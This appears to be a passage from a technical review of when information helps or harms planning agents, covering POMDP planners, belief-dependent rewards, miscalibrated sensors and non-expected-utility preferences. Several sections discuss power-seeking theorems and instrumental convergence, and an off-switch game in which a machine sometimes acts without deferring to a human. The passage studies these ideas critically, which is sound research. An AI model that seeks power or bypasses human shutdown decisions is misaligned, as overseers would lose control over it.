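Laouar and colleagues build this choice into an existing search method by giving the planner two copies of every action, one that returns the usual observation and one that returns nothing. The search penalises the copies that return observations, so it uses them only where they add enough value.

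They tested the planner on tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks with a noisy sensor, and chasing a target through a grid with about 1.5 million possible observations. It scored higher on average than the three alternatives in every problem, mainly because it could search deeper. All the planners updated their beliefs in the same way, so the differences came from the search. A planner that used entropy to reward observations that looked informative did worst overall, and on two of the problems it scored lower than a planner that ignored all future observations.

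The poor result for entropy fits the earlier finding that bits are an unreliable guide to value. The tests do not measure what share of goals would justify giving up reward for information, since each problem has one fixed goal. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the method's result, which is a weakness when comparing goals. Adding 10 to every reward in the two-road example changes no decision, but it raises the example goal's values from 0.5 and 0.75 to 10.5 and 10.75. The forecast is then worth only about 2% of the total, and a planner with κ = 0.05 would ignore it. Laouar and colleagues add that the planner may keep ignoring valuable observations when the search has trouble detecting their value.

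For some agents, gathering information is the goal itself. *Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference* (Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts, 2025) contrasts a robot that checks which exit is open so that it can leave with a robot whose task is surveillance or inspection. For the second kind of task, designers often reward the agent for having a low-entropy belief, but many standard planners cannot handle a reward that depends on the belief. Walraven and colleagues instead use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which one quantity covers both reaching preferred observations and reducing uncertainty. They add a term for uncertainty about the hidden state and combine the result with tree search. In their experiments, the agents gathered information.

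The same kind of bonus can make an agent with another goal overpay for information. Wei warns that a bonus for information may distract an agent from its task unless the task's rewards are large enough. In the two-road example, a bonus of 0.05 for a full bit would make the agent buy the forecast for 0.04 under every goal, including the half of goals for which the forecast is useless.

### What helps a goal and what an agent pursues

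So far, the agent has acquired information whenever the gain exceeded what it gave up. Thorstad argues that theorems about power leave a wider gap between what is useful to an agent and what the agent does. He separates two claims that writers often combine as "instrumental convergence". The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

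Thorstad's example is money, which would help with many of a person's goals. It doesn't follow that the person would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because most people also value fairness, the law and the welfare of others. He adds that arguments about catastrophe require showing something stronger, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The result about free information is an unusually strong case of Goal Realization because it holds for every goal, although the gain may be zero. It does not establish Goal Pursuit. An agent with nothing to gain has no reason to look, and one with something to gain may find that the drawbacks of looking outweigh the benefit. A complete goal includes scruples as well as ambitions, so an agent that values privacy has a reason not to read a colleague's private letters, even if they are lying open on a desk.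 The convexity argument assumes that looking has no such drawbacks.

The amount an agent would give up for information is also limited. In the two-road example, the forecast is worth more than 0.25 under only 1/32 of goals, and never more than 0.5. So even if information has some value to most agents, it doesn't follow that they would go to great lengths to get it.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design artificial agents. The important question is how agents are likely to behave given their designers' choices, and a count over all possible reward functions leaves those choices out. Designers may find it hard to specify good goals, but Thorstad replies that this needs a separate argument. Turner and colleagues themselves caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent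 agents would seek power.

### More states and lower prices

One reply is that the two-road example is too small to be representative. Turner and colleagues suggest that more complex environments probably create stronger incentives to seek power, because they contain more ways for power to be useful. Something similar holds for information. Suppose there are n equally likely hidden states and two actions, A and B, with independent uniform rewards. Let G_A be the sum of A's reward advantage over B across the states where A is better, and let G_B be the sum of B's advantage across the states where B is better. Full information is worth the smaller of the two sums divided by n. The table gives the share of goals under which the agent buys full information.

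| Hidden states | Fee 0.01 | Fee 0.04 | Fee 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 36% | 20% |
| 4 | 83% | 69% | 39% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% | 62% |

With three states and a fee of 0.04, about 57% of goals would pay for full information. As the number of states n grows, the value of full information approaches 1/6 for nearly every goal, so the share that would pay approaches 100% at any fee below 1/6. Lowering the fee also raises the share, but with two states it never exceeds one half.

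The reply assumes that a new state brings new, independent rewards. Thorstad raises a related problem for theorems about shutdown. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, a count over permutations implies that entering it is better for most goals. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that these states are much alike and value them similarly, so counting states would be a poor guide to what it will do.

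The same trick applies to the table. Splitting rain and dry weather into five kinds each gives ten equally likely hidden states. With independent rewards, the share of goals that justify a fee of 0.04 then rises from 36% to 94%. But if drivers care only whether it rains, every goal has the same rewards for all five kinds of rain, and likewise for all five kinds of dry weather, so the share stays at 36%.

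The reply also assumes the fee stays the same as the number of states grows. Finding out which of ten equally likely states holds takes about 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for two states. At 0.04 per bit, full information would cost about 0.133, more than its average value of about 0.115.

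## Goals and agents for which the argument fails

So far, goals have been reward functions over hidden states. With few exceptions, agents have also had correct probabilities, chosen the plan with the highest expected reward, and acted in a world where nobody else responds to what they know. Free information can't lower such an agent's expected reward. A particular step of the proof depends on each of these assumptions, and free information can do harm when one of them fails.

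### Goals about the agent's own beliefs

An agent may care about what it knows as well as about what is true. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of surveillance, where an agent can locate a hidden object by checking every other location, without ever seeing the object. A reward based only on the current state and action cannot reflect that success. The paper therefore defines a ρ-POMDP, in which the reward ρ(b, a) may be any function of the belief b. In an ordinary POMDP, this function is always linear in b.

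Araya-López and colleagues prove that the optimal value remains convex whenever the reward ρ is convex in the belief. Rewards for certainty, such as negative entropy, are convex, so free information still never hurts an agent that earns them. This is because a continuous convex function is the upper envelope of a family of linear functions. The agent is therefore equivalent to one that chooses a report about the hidden state and earns an ordinary reward for its accuracy, like a doctor who must give a diagnosis.

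A concave reward, which favours uncertainty, breaks the proof. Suppose the driver in the two-road example wants to be able to say truthfully afterwards that they did not know the weather. On top of the reward for the road, they get a bonus of 2k·min(b, 1−b), which is k at even odds and 0 at certainty. Under the example goal, the driver expects

- 0.5 + k with no forecast,
- 0.66 + 0.3k with a forecast of accuracy 0.85,
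- 0.75 with a perfect forecast.

If k is 0.4, these totals are 0.9, 0.78 and 0.75, so the more the driver learns, the worse off they are. If k is 0.24, the totals are 0.74, 0.732 and 0.75, so the driver should accept the perfect forecast but refuse the weaker one. Even a tiny bonus makes some information harmful, because a forecast with accuracy below 7/12 reduces the bonus without changing the choice of road.

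The convexity proof fails because the reward for taking a fixed road is no longer linear in the belief. The proof in which the agent ignores the observation also fails. The driver can choose a road as if they had heard nothing, but what they heard still changes their belief, and the reward depends on that belief.

Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, notes that rewards for uncertainty arise in covert control and privacy protection. In one simulation, an agent moves around a 3-by-3 grid whose edges wrap around. It sees only whether its square is black or white, and each move fails with probability 0.2. When the agent is rewarded for being certain of its column, its best guess of the column is right in 98.8 of 100 steps on average, compared with 83.8 for an agent that moves at random. When it is rewarded for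 being uncertain, its best guess is right in only 37.2, close to the 33 expected from blind guessing. The agent can't switch off its sensor, so it has to move in ways that make the colours uninformative.

Molloy also proves that, for every γ below 1, if the reward changes by at most a constant times the distance the belief moves, the optimal value does too, with a larger constant. So an observation that hardly moves the belief can't lower the optimal value much, even when the value is not convex.

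A reward for certainty that is not convex in belief can also penalise information. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) considers an agent that earns 1 whenever the probability it assigns to the most likely state exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the agent in the tiger problem has heard the tiger once on the left. It now assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, which earns it 1. If it listens again, it has a 0.255 chance of hearing the tiger on the right, which would return it to even odds and earn it nothing, so its expected reward drops to 0.745.

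People who avoid medical tests seem to have goals of this general kind. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) models their preference for finding out late with a concave function, but adds that real attitudes are more complicated. People who avoid information often still like tests that can confirm good news but can't establish bad news.

The share of goals about beliefs under which information hurts the agent depends on which goals we allow. Suppose an agent considers s₁ and s₂ equally likely and can watch but not act, and a goal assigns the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order to being certain of s₁, being certain of s₂ and being undecided. This wider class contains six goals, and a perfect forecast makes the agent better off under two of them, worse off under two and neither under two.

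### Goals about what the agent observes

An agent may instead care about its readings. Suppose a boiler is safe with probability 0.7, and the agent earns 1 if the dial reads "safe". A dial with accuracy 0.85 reads "safe" with probability 0.64, and a perfect dial with probability 0.7. A dial stuck on "safe" always earns the agent 1, so the agent does best with the dial that carries no information.

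Convexity itself survives here. If the dial is fixed, the expected reward in hidden state s is

R(s) = Σₒ O(s, o) r(o)

where O(s, o) is the probability of reading o in state s and r(o) is the reward for that reading. This is an ordinary reward function over hidden states, so the optimal value is convex in the belief. But each dial produces a different R. The perfect dial makes the safe state worth 1 and the dangerous state 0, the 85% dial makes them worth 0.85 and 0.15, and the stuck dial makes both worth 1.

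Replacing the dial therefore changes the goal, much as adding the last button press to the webcam display did. Blackwell's theorem does not apply, because it compares channels under the same goal. The guarantee holds again if the agent keeps its old dial and gets a second one whose readings don't affect its reward. The old dial's reading is then one more fact about the world, and the second dial provides free information.

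### Sensors the agent misjudges

The proof averages optimal values using the agent's own probabilities. If these are wrong, information can raise the reward the agent expects while lowering the reward it gets. Suppose the driver with the example goal believes that a forecast has accuracy 0.85, but its real accuracy is q. The driver follows it, and their true expected reward is

0.75q + 0.15(1−q) = 0.15 + 0.6q

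Always taking A would give the driver 0.5, so the forecast does harm whenever q is below 7/12. If the forecast is no better than a coin toss, the driver expects 0.66 but gets 0.45 on average.

The attainable set has not shrunk, because the driver could still ignore the forecast and take A. Jensen's inequality still holds for the optimal values the driver computes. But those values differ from what the driver will get, so the driver picks the wrong plan.

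An agent can lose in the same way under many other goals. If it believes a worthless forecast is 85% accurate, it acts on the forecast under 39% of goals, the same ones that would gain from a forecast that really was 85% accurate. It does worse under all of these goals except those for which the two roads are equally good without a forecast. With four independent uniform rewards, its true expected reward, averaged over goals, falls from 0.617 to 0.596, while the agent believes it has risen to 0.644. Trusting the forecast at 85% lowers the true average unless the forecast is right at least about 65% of the time.

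Trusting a signal too little is less dangerous than trusting it too much. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies agents whose new belief is a distorted version of the correct one. In one example, a good and a bad state are equally likely. Staying out gives a reward of 0, while acting gives 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, so acting is worthwhile only if the probability of the good state is above 0.6. A signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16. An agent that overreacts to the favourable signal and believes the probability is 5/8 will act. Its expected reward before the signal arrives is then −5/3, compared with 0 without the signal.

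An agent that moves only halfway from its prior to the correct belief never does worse with a signal than without one, but it can do worse with a more informative signal. In the same decision problem, this agent's expected reward is 5 with a signal that makes the correct probability either 0 or 3/4. If a more informative signal replaces the 3/4 with either 5/8 or 7/8, the expected reward falls to about 4.6, because when the correct probability is 5/8, the agent believes it is 9/16 and wrongly stays out.

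Whitmeyer considers all updating rules that apply a fixed distortion (possibly none) to correct beliefs. Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision problem. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) similarly finds that unless the updating rule is essentially Bayesian, ranking information by its value in decision problems generally can't reproduce the garbling order.

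A wrong model can also keep an agent from making the observations that would correct it. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) describes an agent that always runs the experiment from which it expects to learn most. It can repeat a noisy measurement of an unknown quantity, or run a second experiment whose result it wrongly thinks it already knows, apart from noise. If the noise has the same variance as the agent's initial uncertainty, the agent still expects about 0.007 bits from the hundredth measurement and nothing from the second experiment, so it never runs the experiment that would reveal its error. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns more generally that experiments that look highly informative under a wrong model may yield less information than expected.

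### Agents that do not choose the best plan

The convexity proof assumes that the agent chooses the best action for each belief. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) replace this choice with a fixed rule that turns beliefs into actions. They prove that, with finitely many hidden states, more information never lowers the rule's expected reward if and only if that reward is convex in the belief.

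Suppose a driver with the example goal takes road A only if the probability of s₁ is at least 0.8, and otherwise takes B. At a belief of 0.8, the driver takes A and expects 0.74. A forecast then moves the belief to 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. At 0.9 the driver expects 0.82, but at 0.7 they switch to B and expect only 0.32, although A would still be worth 0.66. The forecast therefore lowers the driver's average expected value from 0.74 to 0.57.

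Iqbal and Rainforth point out that uncertainty about the rule can sometimes restore the guarantee. If the driver's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the weather, the expected reward at belief b is

1.2b² − 0.9b + 0.6

This is convex, so free forecasts never lower the average over thresholds. But for every individual threshold except the correct one, 5/12, some forecast does harm.

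New information can do harm when memory is limited and the new displaces the old. Suppose a driver who starts at even odds can remember only the latest forecast. If they hear one with accuracy 0.85 and then one with accuracy 0.65, the value of the example goal drops from 0.66 to 0.54. The driver can't prevent this by ignoring the later forecast, because hearing it erases the earlier one. A driver who could choose which forecast to remember would lose nothing.

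Limited computation can have a similar effect, which is why Laouar and colleagues' planner did better when it ignored some of its future observations.

### Preferences that violate expected utility

Some agents have correct beliefs and clear preferences but don't maximise the expectation of any reward. Expected utility theory relies on the independence condition, which requires an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B also to prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, if the rest of the probability goes to the same thing in both cases. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates this condition will sometimes refuse free information.

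The Allais paradox gives an example. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person gets nothing unless an event with an 11% chance occurs. If it does, they get whichever they chose of $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If they can find out whether the event has occurred before they choose, they will take the certain million when it has. This gives them an 11% chance of $1 million overall, which they like less than the 10% chance of $5 million they could get by choosing without knowing, so they would rather not find out.

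The proof fails because the person's valuation of a plan is not linear in the probabilities of its outcomes. The person could still take the gamble after the news arrives, but they know that they won't. Whitmeyer cites a result that Blackwell's ordering holds for almost all decision-makers with uncertainty-averse preferences if they can commit to their actions in advance.

Wakker uses the refusal of information to argue for the independence condition. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, replies that the argument depends on the same event settling both lotteries. If a separate event settles each lottery, learning what happened may let the person pick the lottery that turned out well, so they may want the information.

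David Kelsey asks whether it is irrational to refuse a test for a gene that causes death at around 40 just to avoid living with the knowledge. Wakker answers that a person should be indifferent to the test if its result affects no future action or utility. Dread of the result does affect utility, so on this view a patient who refuses the test has a goal about their own beliefs and need not violate the independence axiom.

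Some other departures from expected utility do not cause this failure. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) considers an agent that has a set of possible starting beliefs and, after each observation, picks the action with the best worst case. Blackwell's ordering still holds for the form of ambiguity that the paper defines.

### Other agents who react

A theorem about one agent doesn't cover cases where other agents learn what it knows and respond. *HSVI for zs-POSGs using Concavity, Convexity and Lipschitz Properties* (Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye, 2022) builds on a result by Wiggers and colleagues about zero-sum games with hidden states, where each player gains what the other loses. In these games, the value to the maximising player is concave in the distribution of that player's private history and convex in the distribution of the opponent's, provided that what the history in question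 implies about the other player's history stays fixed.

On average, a player therefore does no better when its own private history becomes public, and no worse when its opponent's does. For example, an agent that hides a coin and earns 1 if its opponent guesses the wrong side can expect 1/2 while the coin is hidden and 0 once the opponent sees it. Information that only the agent receives can't hurt it in a zero-sum game, because it only adds to the strategies the agent can use to guarantee a result. In other games, such information can hurt. Kelsey mentions a person who refuses a cancer test because a positive result would make it impossible to buy medical insurance.

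*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a machine and a human who receive the same payoff but see different things. The machine can act, shut itself down, or wait and let the human decide. Giving either one better information never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together, but it doesn't necessarily make the machine defer to the human more.

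In one example, a computer has system version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and only the machine can see which of two types of code it has to run. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the machine should always wait, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole version number, the machine should wait with one type of code and run the other without asking, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. Always waiting would then give only 7/6, because the human could not infer the type of code from the machine's decision to wait.

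Garber and colleagues also show that a less informed machine may defer less. If the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss. But if the human ignores what the machine's waiting reveals, giving the human more information can lower even the shared payoff.

### Rare goals and common agents

A goal can make the argument fail by itself only if it concerns the agent's own beliefs or sensor readings rather than hidden states. Goals that favour ignorance are unusual outside matters such as privacy and dread. Goals about readings may be common, because designers can often reward only what a sensor registers, but they make the argument fail only when someone changes that sensor.

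Failures that come from the agent or its surroundings are much more common. No real agent has a perfect model or unlimited memory and computation, many people violate independence, and most agents act among others who respond to what they know. Information can harm an agent under these conditions, but it usually doesn't. In the two-road example, an agent that treats a forecast as 85% reliable when it is right only 70% of the time still gains from it on average over goals.
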